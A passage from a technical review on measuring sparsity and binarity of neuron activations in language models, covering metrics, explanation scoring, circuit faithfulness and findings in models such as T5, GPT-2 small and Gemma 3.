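The most direct measure of sparsity is the share of values that are exactly zero. It suits ReLU and TopK but not GELU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that this measure counts a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise makes it useless. The usual fix is to count only values above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

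If a GELU neuron's input varies across tokens like a standard normal variable, its output is more than 0.01 away from zero on 98% of tokens, so by that rule the neuron is almost always on. Counting only outputs above 0.01 lowers the share to 49%, because this excludes GELU's small negative outputs. The share falls to 37% with a threshold of 0.2 and to 13% with a threshold of 1.

The same threshold can also be stricter for some units than for others. The rescaling that lowers an L1 penalty without changing the model's output can also reduce the number of values above a fixed threshold. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem in sparse autoencoders. Because features have different scales, ranking them by absolute value makes the large-scale ones look active nearly all the time. Setting each unit's threshold relative to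 its typical "on" value reduces this problem.

Some measures need no threshold. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six properties that they thought a good one should have. For example, adding a zero to the list should raise sparsity, and duplicating the whole list should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index, best known as a measure of economic inequality, has all six. With $c_{(1)}$ to $c_{(N)}$ as the absolute values in increasing order, it is

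$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}\right)$$

The Hoyer index compares the sum of the values with the square root of their summed squares:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt N - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt N - 1}$$

Both are 0 when all values are equal. When only one value is non-zero, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is $1 - 1/N$. For the four patterns of eight neurons introduced earlier, they give:

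| Pattern | Share of zeros | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and graded | 0 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sparse and graded | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Near-binary, not sparse | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Sparse and near-binary | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The two sparse patterns have six zeros each, but the graded one scores higher because one of its active values is much larger than the other. The Gini index is also higher for the pattern with no zeros than for the near-binary pattern with two zeros. Both indices measure how unevenly the total is spread, so they mix sparsity with binarity. When all the "on" values are equal, the Gini index is exactly the share of zeros. Making activations more binary can therefore lower the index even if no extra neuron turns on. The Hoyer index also depends on the length of the list, so it is a poor way to compare layers of different widths. Duplicating the last pattern,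 for example, lowers its Hoyer index from 0.77 to 0.67.

Another approach is to measure how many values the model needs. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the largest values until they make up a fraction $p$ of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. In the dense and graded pattern, $p = 0.9$ keeps six of the eight values and $p = 0.5$ keeps three. The "critical sparsity" is the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its performance. It measures how much sparsity a model tolerates, so it can be high even if the model itself produces no zeros. Critical sparsity also varies substantially from task to task.

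### Where to count, and over which units

The result also depends on the site, which is the place in the model where the values are measured. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports figures for a ReLU version of MMFreeLM, a language model that uses a recurrent layer instead of attention. In the MLP's hidden layer, 87.6% of values were zero. At most other sites the share was between 1% and 3%, and less than a quarter of the model's multiplications involved a zero. Gated MLPs have several possible sites within one layer. In Gemma 3 models, Szatkowski and colleagues found that the product of the two branches tolerated the most zeros, while the gate branch alone tolerated no more than the MLP's input did.

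Sparsity in the residual stream depends on the choice of axes, because its coordinates have no special status. The state (1, 0) is half zeros, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has none. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Sparse weights give the axes a meaning, since each neuron reads from only a few coordinates. Residual stream values were still rarely exactly zero, so they measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. But a single huge coordinate also produces high kurtosis, even if it is always on and so not sparse over time.

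An average over all units doesn't show which ones fire. If exactly 10 of 100 neurons are active on every token, each neuron might fire on 10% of tokens, or ten might fire on every token while the other ninety are dead. Only the firing rates of individual neurons distinguish these cases. *Sparse Transformer* counts a neuron as dead if it fires on less than one in a million tokens of the validation text. A cut-off this low requires a lot of text, since a neuron that fires on one token in a million on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million. Dense units, at the other extreme, fire on a large share of tokens. There is no standard cut-off for these, so the full distribution of firing rates is more informative than a count.

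### Measuring how binary an activation is

The histogram of a near-binary activation over many tokens has two narrow peaks with a gap between them. If the unit is also sparse, most tokens fall in the peak at zero, and the "on" values may be visible only on a logarithmic axis.

Consider two neurons that are exactly 0 on 90% of tokens. On the other 10%, both have an average activation of 2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for neuron A and 2 for neuron B. An on/off indicator predicts the average "on" value when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If $p$ is the firing rate, $m$ the mean when on and $s$ the standard deviation when on, the indicator accounts for a variance of $p(1-p)m^2$ and misses $ps^2$. The share of variance that it explains is therefore

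$$R^2 = \frac{(1-p)m^2}{(1-p)m^2 + s^2}$$

For neuron A this is 3.6/3.64, or about 99%, and for neuron B it is 3.6/7.6, or about 47%. The firing rates in the table assume that A's "on" values follow a normal distribution and B's follow an exponential one, which has many small values and a few large ones.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, threshold at 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Firing rate, threshold at 1 | 10% | 6% |
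| Firing rate, threshold at 3 | 0% | 2% |
| Variance explained by the indicator | 99% | 47% |

The neurons are equally sparse at the natural threshold of 0, but only A is near-binary. B's 47% is typical of an entirely graded neuron, not a half-binary one, because any neuron with exponentially distributed "on" values scores close to 50% if it fires rarely. The bimodality coefficient, a common test for two peaks, would not separate A from B. It is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis, and values above 0.56 suggest two peaks. A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.73, both above the cutoff, because the many zeros raise the coefficient for both.

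Two simple measures of how far a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 is from binary are the entropy $-g\log_2 g - (1-g)\log_2(1-g)$ and $4g(1-g)$. Both are 0 when the gate is fully closed or open and 1 when it is half open. At $g = 0.9$, they are 0.47 and 0.36. Either measure must be computed for each input and then averaged. A gate that is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest then correctly scores 0, whereas putting its average value of 0.1 into $4g(1-g)$ gives 0.36. A gate stuck at 1 also scores 0, although it carries no information about the input.

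Applying these measures to neurons requires rescaling their activations to lie between 0 and 1, which can make a graded neuron look binary. If a neuron has values of 1, 2 and 3 and a single outlier of 100, dividing by the maximum turns the first three into 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which all score below 0.12 on $4g(1-g)$.

Entropy can also separate the information in the on/off pattern from the information in the sizes. *BitSparse* gives the number of bits per activation as $h(\rho) + (1-\rho)(d-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of zeros, $h$ is the same entropy function and $d$ is the number of bits in the storage format. With 93% zeros and 16-bit numbers, the on/off pattern takes about 0.37 bits and the sizes take up to 1.05 bits. The sizes would take the full 1.05 bits only if all possible sizes were equally likely, and they would take none if there were a single "on" value.

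A model may not use all the information in its activations. Researchers can test this by replacing each activation with one of two fixed values and measuring how much the loss rises. Gao and colleagues did this in the circuits of their weight-sparse models. They gave each component a low and a high level and replaced every activation with whichever level was closer. They found starting levels by trying cuts at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each component's range, then gradually moved the activations from their original values to the two levels. Many circuits could still do their tasks afterwards.

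How much accuracy a model loses when its activations are forced to two levels depends on how far it can adapt. *SpikingMamba* (2025) reports that forcing activations to 0 or 1 in Mamba2, a language model that is not a transformer, lowered average accuracy by up to 9.7%. Some of that loss may have come from using 1 as the "on" level when typical values were larger. *SHADE* (2018) describes a more lenient test on image classifiers, which replaced one layer's ReLU with a two-level function and then trained the later layers further. The networks kept their accuracy. This suggests that two levels can carry enough information for the task, but the original network may still have used the exact sizes of its activations.

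Some components are easy to understand even though this replacement works poorly for them. Gao and colleagues describe one with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Other components have values that grow steadily through the text, which helps an attention head favour recent tokens. Binarity and circuit size can also conflict as measures. At a fixed model size, allowing more non-zero weights generally made the circuits easier to binarise but larger.

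### On/off status near the threshold

A unit just above its threshold counts as on, but a very small change can turn it off. For example, if a TopK coder with K = 2 gives three features scores of 3.0, 1.20 and 1.15, their activations are 3.0, 1.20 and 0. If the third score then rises by 0.1, the second feature turns off and the third jumps from 0 to 1.25.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia, a family of open language models. Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, setting one feature in the earlier layer to zero changed which features were active in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the feature by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases.

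These switches matter for attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another. The graphs use derivatives to predict the effect of changing a feature, on the assumption that the same features stay active. When the set of active features did change, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, on average. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, zeroing a feature also switched at least one other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but those switches accounted for only 5% of the change. A ReLU feature that turns on starts from zero, whereas a TopK feature jumps straight to the cutoff. Li did not test binary coders, in which every switch would be a full step between 0 and 1.

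Li corrected the graphs by applying TopK again to the predicted scores. For one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature changes from 74% of the true change to 12%. However, when Li wrote the corrected features back into the model, they predicted its behaviour less well. On a test of subject-verb agreement, the average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that switched implied a larger change than occurred in the model's own activations, and a change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some of the switching therefore comes from the autoencoder, not the model. Li ran this test on only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

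### Judging descriptions of neurons and features

A common way to interpret a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this measures only recall, the share of active inputs that fit the description. It ignores precision, the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron is active. In their example, a neuron sees two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds only to the pets. The last column of the table adds the F1 score, which combines the two:

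$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

People who see only the images that activate a neuron would give a perfect score to a description that is too broad, such as "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and only five, including F1 and ordinary correlation, reliably gave lower scores to descriptions that were too narrow or too broad.

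A neuron's top-activating examples leave out its weaker activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes an image-model neuron whose strongest activations are on snow and whose weaker ones are on dogs. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. The choice of dataset matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a neuron's top sentences often had a clear pattern within one dataset and a different pattern in another.

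One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) divides each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and takes the same number of examples from each. The sampling method matters much less for a near-binary unit, because all its firings have about the same strength. Tests that use mostly strong examples therefore favour graded units over binary ones.

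Automated scores replace the human judge with a language model. In Quirke and colleagues' version, the model writes a description of a feature from 40 passages in which it fires. The model then sees 50 new passages in which the feature fires and 50 random ones in which it does not. In the detection test, the model uses the description to judge whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. A description that captures only the general topic can therefore do well at detection but should do worse at fuzzing.

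Some scores use plain accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, as the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly. If a feature is active in 1% of passages, the description "never fires" would be 99% accurate on ordinary text. Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages prevents this but understates the effect of false positives on ordinary text. If a description leads the judge to recognise 90% of the active passages and wrongly flag 5% of the inactive ones, the F1 score is 0.92 on the balanced sample. In 10,000 ordinary passages, 100 of them active, the judge would make 90 correct detections and 495 false ones, and F1 would be 0.26.

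Random inactive passages also make the test easy. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature for words about searching that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, but a close reading of the passages turned up several uses of such words on which it did not fire. Inactive passages that resemble the active ones might have revealed these misses.

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, say that automated scores align closely with human judgement. But a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that, in many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A score must therefore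 be compared with one from a random model before it counts as evidence about what training produced.

An ordinary average can hide low scores on the features that fire most. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.4. The ordinary average is 0.90. Weighting each feature by its firing rate gives 0.48, because the low-scoring feature produces more than four-fifths of all firings. The weighted average therefore describes a typical firing rather than a typical feature. In some of Quirke and colleagues' experiments, the choice of average determined whether binary or graded features scored higher. The weighted average can be unstable, because one very frequent feature may dominate it and a sample of a hundred features may miss that feature.

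### Circuit size, faithfulness and completeness

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by the number of non-zero weights connecting its components. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they search for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, then average the sizes. Their search method learns an on/off mask over components, and it found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks components by estimated effect. Because the result depends on the search method, a measured size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

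A circuit can also be small because the model is weak. A model that predicts the next token from the current one alone has little computation to explain. Gao and colleagues guard against this by comparing models with similar overall loss and requiring every circuit to reach the same loss on the task. Circuit size also depends on what counts as a component. *Sparse Transformer* counts only MLP neurons, so its circuit sizes leave out the computation in attention layers.

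That paper uses two further measures, both based on the probability that the model gives to a chosen next token:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability when the circuit's neurons are set to zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit were mostly lowering the probability.

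A circuit from a weak model can score high on faithfulness because the measure compares it only with that model. If the full model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the circuit gives it 0.19, faithfulness is 0.95. But the circuit's loss is 1.66, far above Gao and colleagues' limit of 0.15.

A circuit can score well on completeness because removing it causes damage that has little to do with the task. If the circuit includes a neuron that nearly every prediction relies on, removing that neuron lowers the probability of the chosen token, whatever the other neurons in the circuit do. Removing a component can also understate its importance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites evidence that later components can start compensating when an earlier one is removed.

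The value used to replace a removed activation also matters. Zero is close to the average for a neuron that rarely fires, but it can be far outside the usual range for one that is mostly on. Gao and colleagues fix removed components at their average activation. They acknowledge that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which their circuits did not consistently pass. Causal scrubbing replaces components outside the circuit with values from other inputs, and swaps values within the circuit if the explanation treats them as equivalent. If an explanation specifies only that a unit is on, any of its "on" values should work equally well. A perfectly binary unit has only one "on" value, so it passes that part of the test automatically, even if it is polysemantic.

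## What is seen in transformers trained in the ordinary way

Ordinary training makes many activations zero or nearly zero, even without a penalty on activations or a TopK rule. Researchers have measured how common this is and, less often, whether the remaining values are near-binary. Others have looked for neurons in ordinary models that people can understand. Any method that adds sparsity to make models easier to interpret has to improve on those neurons.

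### Zeros in ReLU models

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured the share of non-zero MLP activations in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. The share started at about 50%, because random weights give a neuron a positive input about as often as a negative one. By the end of training it averaged 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the share was 6.3%. That model normally uses GELU, and switching to ReLU to get exact zeros lowered its accuracy only from 47.8% to 47.6%.

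Li and colleagues counted how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired over 409,600 tokens, to check that the low average didn't come from a few neurons that are always on. A few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, about 93.5% fired on fewer than a tenth, and every neuron fired at least once. The set of active neurons therefore changes from token to token.

This sparsity doesn't require meaningful data. When Li and colleagues trained the image classifier on random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also emerged when both the images and labels were random and no pair was repeated, so the model had nothing to learn. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process is responsible, since the first gradient steps in a simplified model reduce the activations. Sparse activations alone are therefore weak evidence that neurons represent meaningful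 features.

Deeper and wider models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. But widening the MLP increased the number of active neurons, which matters more than the percentage to someone trying to explain a layer's output.

### Newer models

The October 2026 measurements in *BitSparse* showed that squared-ReLU models are also sparse, with about 82% zeros in a small transformer and 93% in Nemotron-H-8B. The Nemotron figure varied very little between batches of text, and the lowest average in any of the 256 batches was 91.8%. But each of Nemotron's MLP layers has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 are still active on a typical token, compared with about 80 of 3,072 in T5-Base.

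Most current language models have gated MLPs, which produce almost no exact zeros. For these models, Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the share of activations that can be set to zero without much harm to the model. The last column of the table gives the number of activations left, which is the remaining share multiplied by the layer's width.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per layer |
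|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, but Qwen2.5 3B tolerates 71%, more than the 32B version. Further training can matter as much as size, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B tolerates 84%.

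Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of sparsity. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that about as many activations can be set to zero inside its experts as in other models without much loss in performance.

These figures describe what a model can do without. The small values are still present when it runs normally, so an explanation of its exact output has to account for them. They can also matter for particular behaviours. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons selected for their negative activations help determine when a model switches from one language to another. Treating every negative value as "off" would hide that role.

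### Layers that look more binary

Sparse activations are not necessarily near-binary, since the non-zero values can still vary. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, describe two extreme ways a layer could encode information. In a "continuous shared subspace", every token uses all the neurons, and the information lies in how strongly each one fires. In a "binary representation", the information lies in which neurons are on. A binary representation needs more neurons because an on/off value carries less information than a graded one. Each of its neurons should also fire on only a few tokens.

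Wild and Anderson trained a six-layer ReLU transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on a single token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Among neurons that fired at least once in a 512-token sequence, they also calculated the share of the sequence's tokens on which the median neuron fired.

| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in the batch | Median firing rate in a sequence |
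|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 0.6% |

Layers 0 and 5 have similar shares of active neurons on a single token, but for different reasons. About 90% of the zeros in layer 0 come from neurons that are silent throughout the batch, so these zeros can't distinguish one token from another. In layer 5, such neurons account for less than 5% of the zeros, and nearly all the neurons fire on some tokens but not on others. Wild and Anderson conclude that layer 0 is closer to the continuous extreme and that the last two layers are closer to the binary one.

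The silent neurons in this model are unused. After 50,000 of the million training steps, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that was inactive in one batch, about 30% of the total. This did not affect the model's accuracy for the rest of training, whereas switching off the same share of neurons at random made performance collapse.

The evidence for a binary code is weaker, because these counts measure only sparsity. Wild and Anderson didn't measure the sizes of the non-zero activations, so their results don't show whether those sizes cluster around one "on" value. They also expect the number of active neurons in a binary code to vary widely between tokens, but they report only the average.

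The differences between layers also vary from model to model. Wild and Anderson found the most active neurons per token in their model's middle layers, while Li and colleagues found more in the first and last few layers of T5. When Wild and Anderson cut the peak learning rate to a third, the share of layer 0's neurons that fired somewhere in the batch rose from 13% to 37%. Layer 6 of a 14-layer model also used very few of its neurons, so low use is not unique to the first layer.

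### A possible switch in GPT-2 small

Balogh argues in more detail for binary behaviour, using the last MLP of GPT-2 small (layer 11). Balogh fitted the best linear function from the MLP's input to its output on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and used the error of this fit to measure how much nonlinear processing each token receives. Balogh then looked for neurons whose firing rates differed most between the least nonlinear quarter of tokens and the most nonlinear 5%, counting a neuron as on if its output was above 0.1.

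Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. The seven mostly-on neurons fired on 75% to 99% of the nearly linear tokens and 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh interprets the seven as a "consensus" that is on by default, and neuron 2123 as an "exception handler" that fires when the consensus breaks down. The table groups tokens by how many of the seven are on. Its last column shows how perplexity changed when Balogh set the whole MLP's output to zero for the tokens in each group. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an increase means worse predictions.

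| Number of the seven on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Length of the MLP's output vector | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
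| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The number of active neurons clearly predicts how much the MLP matters. Removing it raises perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons is on and by 10.1% where all of them are. Both the output length and the increase in perplexity change gradually across the table, whereas a single switch should produce a sharp break somewhere. This looks more like a graded quantity that eight neurons track together.

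Balogh also suggests skipping the MLP on tokens where the consensus holds, arguing that its contribution there is mostly noise. The perplexity figures don't support that. When they are converted to losses and weighted by the number of tokens, the groups with six or seven active neurons account for about 42% of the total harm from removing the MLP. The group with no active neurons accounts for about 5%, because it contains so few tokens.

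The experiment removed the output of all 3,072 neurons at once, so it also doesn't show that the on/off states control anything. When Balogh set only neuron 2123 to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Balogh accepts that this neuron is a sign of the breakdown and not its cause.

#### The random controls

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, meaning that both fire on only 2% to 7% of the tokens where at least one does. Most of this exclusivity follows from the firing rates. Neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3%. If they were independent, both would fire on 8.8% of tokens and at least one on 80.7%, making them 89% exclusive, compared with the measured 95.7%. There is a real association, since the two fire together 59% less often than expected by chance,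 but they still do so on more than 18,000 tokens.

Balogh then drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that are usually on and one that rarely is. The average exclusivity was higher in 220 of them than in the real group. Neuron 2123's firing rate falls by 94 percentage points between the top and bottom rows of the table, while the largest drop in any random group was 54 points.

This is the best evidence that the eight neurons are special, but the comparison with random groups favours them. Balogh chose the eight because their firing rates differ between linear and nonlinear tokens, so they were likely to be related to one another. The random groups were not selected this way. A fairer control would measure the drop for neurons chosen in the same way, but for some other property of tokens.

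Balogh also repeated the analysis on an untrained GPT-2 small, where neuron 2123 fired on about 78% of tokens regardless of the other seven. This rules out the shape of GELU as the explanation for the pattern. But these eight neurons have no special role in an untrained network, so the comparison provides little evidence about how unusual the pattern is among trained neurons.

#### Whether binarising loses nothing

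Balogh's claim that binarising loses "essentially no information" comes from a classifier that predicts whether a token is in the most nonlinear quarter. Its inputs were the activations of eight neurons, only one of which belongs to the consensus group. The classifier was 79.2% accurate with on/off values and 78.8% accurate with the original ones. But always guessing that a token is not in the top quarter is 75% accurate, so the eight neurons add only about four points in either form. The original activations therefore contain little information about this question that binarising could lose.

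When Balogh used the same neurons to predict the length of the MLP's output, they explained 36% of the variance with their original activations and 22% with binarised ones. Balogh concludes that the decision to make a correction is binary, and that the size of an activation matters only for how much correction the MLP makes. Both tests used a separate predictor and never ran the model itself with binarised activations, so they don't show how much its own predictions would worsen.

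Balogh also argues that smooth functions fit the MLP badly. Polynomials of degree two to seven explained at most 6% of the variance in the nonlinear part of layer 9's output, and at most 26% in layer 11. But a sum of thousands of graded GELU neurons could be just as hard to fit with a polynomial, so the poor fit isn't evidence for binary neurons over graded ones.

#### Other layers and larger models

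Balogh found a consensus group in only five of GPT-2 small's twelve layers (0, 7, 8, 10 and 11). In layers 0 and 7, the group is a single neuron. Layers 4 to 6 have no comparable structure.

The pattern didn't recur in GPT-2 medium or large either, but Balogh tested the neurons with the same numbers as those in the small model. Neurons that share a number in different models are unrelated, so the larger models might have a similar group elsewhere. If they don't, the reason may be that a narrow MLP has to use its neurons more like switches. Balogh considers this the most important alternative explanation, because the pattern would then be a way of coping with limited capacity and might be little help in understanding larger models.

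### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Neurons don't have to be near-binary to be useful for explaining a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with the features of sparse autoencoders. In this paper, "sparse" means that a circuit needs few neurons, though those neurons may fire often and at many different strengths.

The main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to that preference, kept the highest-ranked neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations.

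The result depended on the method used to rank the neurons. With integrated gradients, a common method that changes a neuron's activation in small steps and averages the gradient along the way, neurons gave somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. RelP instead treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each input, so it needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with autoencoder features closed. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position.

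Part of the advantage of sparse autoencoders in earlier circuit studies may therefore have come from the ranking method. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, the part of a layer's activations that an autoencoder's features don't explain, because neurons are the model's actual components.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also examined what individual neurons do. They prompted a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced a circuit of 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output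 the capitals of other states.

Rescaling the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. This is much stronger causal evidence than Balogh has for neuron 2123.

Of the 23 neurons in this example, 13 have labels that refer to negative activations, so a complete account of any of these needs at least three states (negative, near zero and positive) rather than just off and on. The example also leaves out the 234 neurons with less meaningful descriptions, which makes the result look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

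### Signs in the residual stream

Values in the residual stream are rarely zero, but each is either positive or negative. Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that the sign of each coordinate encodes meaning and its size encodes confidence. The signs would then form a binary code with no sparsity.

In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Nalagatla replaced every value in the final state with +1 or −1. The original model's top-ranked token stayed in the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts, but in first place for only 38% to 63%. Nalagatla could also count matching signs to recognise words from 175 categories, such as animals and professions, with few errors.

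Signs can preserve a lot of information even if individual coordinates mean nothing. If a long list of values follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the list of their signs has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, with the original list. The same would be true after rotating the residual stream to arbitrary new axes. Taking the signs after a random rotation, undoing the rotation, and comparing the result with signs taken on the original axes would show whether the original coordinates are special.

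Nalagatla also flipped the signs associated with a category while the model was running. This made words from that category much less likely, while flipping the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. The words became less likely only when Nalagatla flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates at once, so no single coordinate controlled the category by itself.

In another control, Nalagatla forced the same coordinates to take their expected signs. This had almost no effect, which Nalagatla takes as proof that the sign matters and the size doesn't. But this control doesn't change a coordinate that already has the expected sign, whereas flipping the sign changes the coordinate's value by twice its size. The result is equally consistent with an ordinary graded feature spread over hundreds of coordinates.

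### Why observation cannot establish a cause

To find out whether sparsity makes neurons easier to understand, researchers have to change the sparsity and keep everything else the same, which they can't do by observing finished models. In Wild and Anderson's model, for example, the two layers with the fewest active neurons per token are also the two closest to the output. If their neurons were easier to describe, the reason could be their sparsity or the tendency of neurons near the output to promote particular words. Comparing models has the same problem, since Gemma 3 27B tolerates more zeros than Gemma 3 1B but is also larger and more capable.

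Neurons could also be sparse because they respond to one specific thing. A neuron that responds only to Polish surnames will rarely fire, because Polish surnames are rare in most text. Such neurons would produce a correlation between sparsity and interpretability even if sparsity did nothing to make them understandable. In that case, forcing a polysemantic neuron to fire less often might just make it respond to fewer examples of each of its unrelated meanings.

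## Experiments that force MLP neurons to be sparse

Training experiments can separate these explanations better. Researchers train two models on the same text, constrain the neurons of only one, and compare how easily people or language models can describe each model's neurons. The constraint usually also changes something else, such as the loss, the number of neurons or the amount of computation, which may account for part of any gain in interpretability.

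### Softmax linear units

An early experiment of this kind, from 2022, replaced the activation function. GELU is close to $x$ times a sigmoid of $1.7x$, which each neuron computes from its own input alone. Elhage and colleagues swapped the sigmoid for a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a softmax linear unit (SoLU) layer, large values suppress small ones, so inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). The function also penalises features that are spread over several neurons. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU was designed in the hope that training would put each feature on its own neuron. The activations are only approximately sparse, and nothing pushes the large ones towards a common value.

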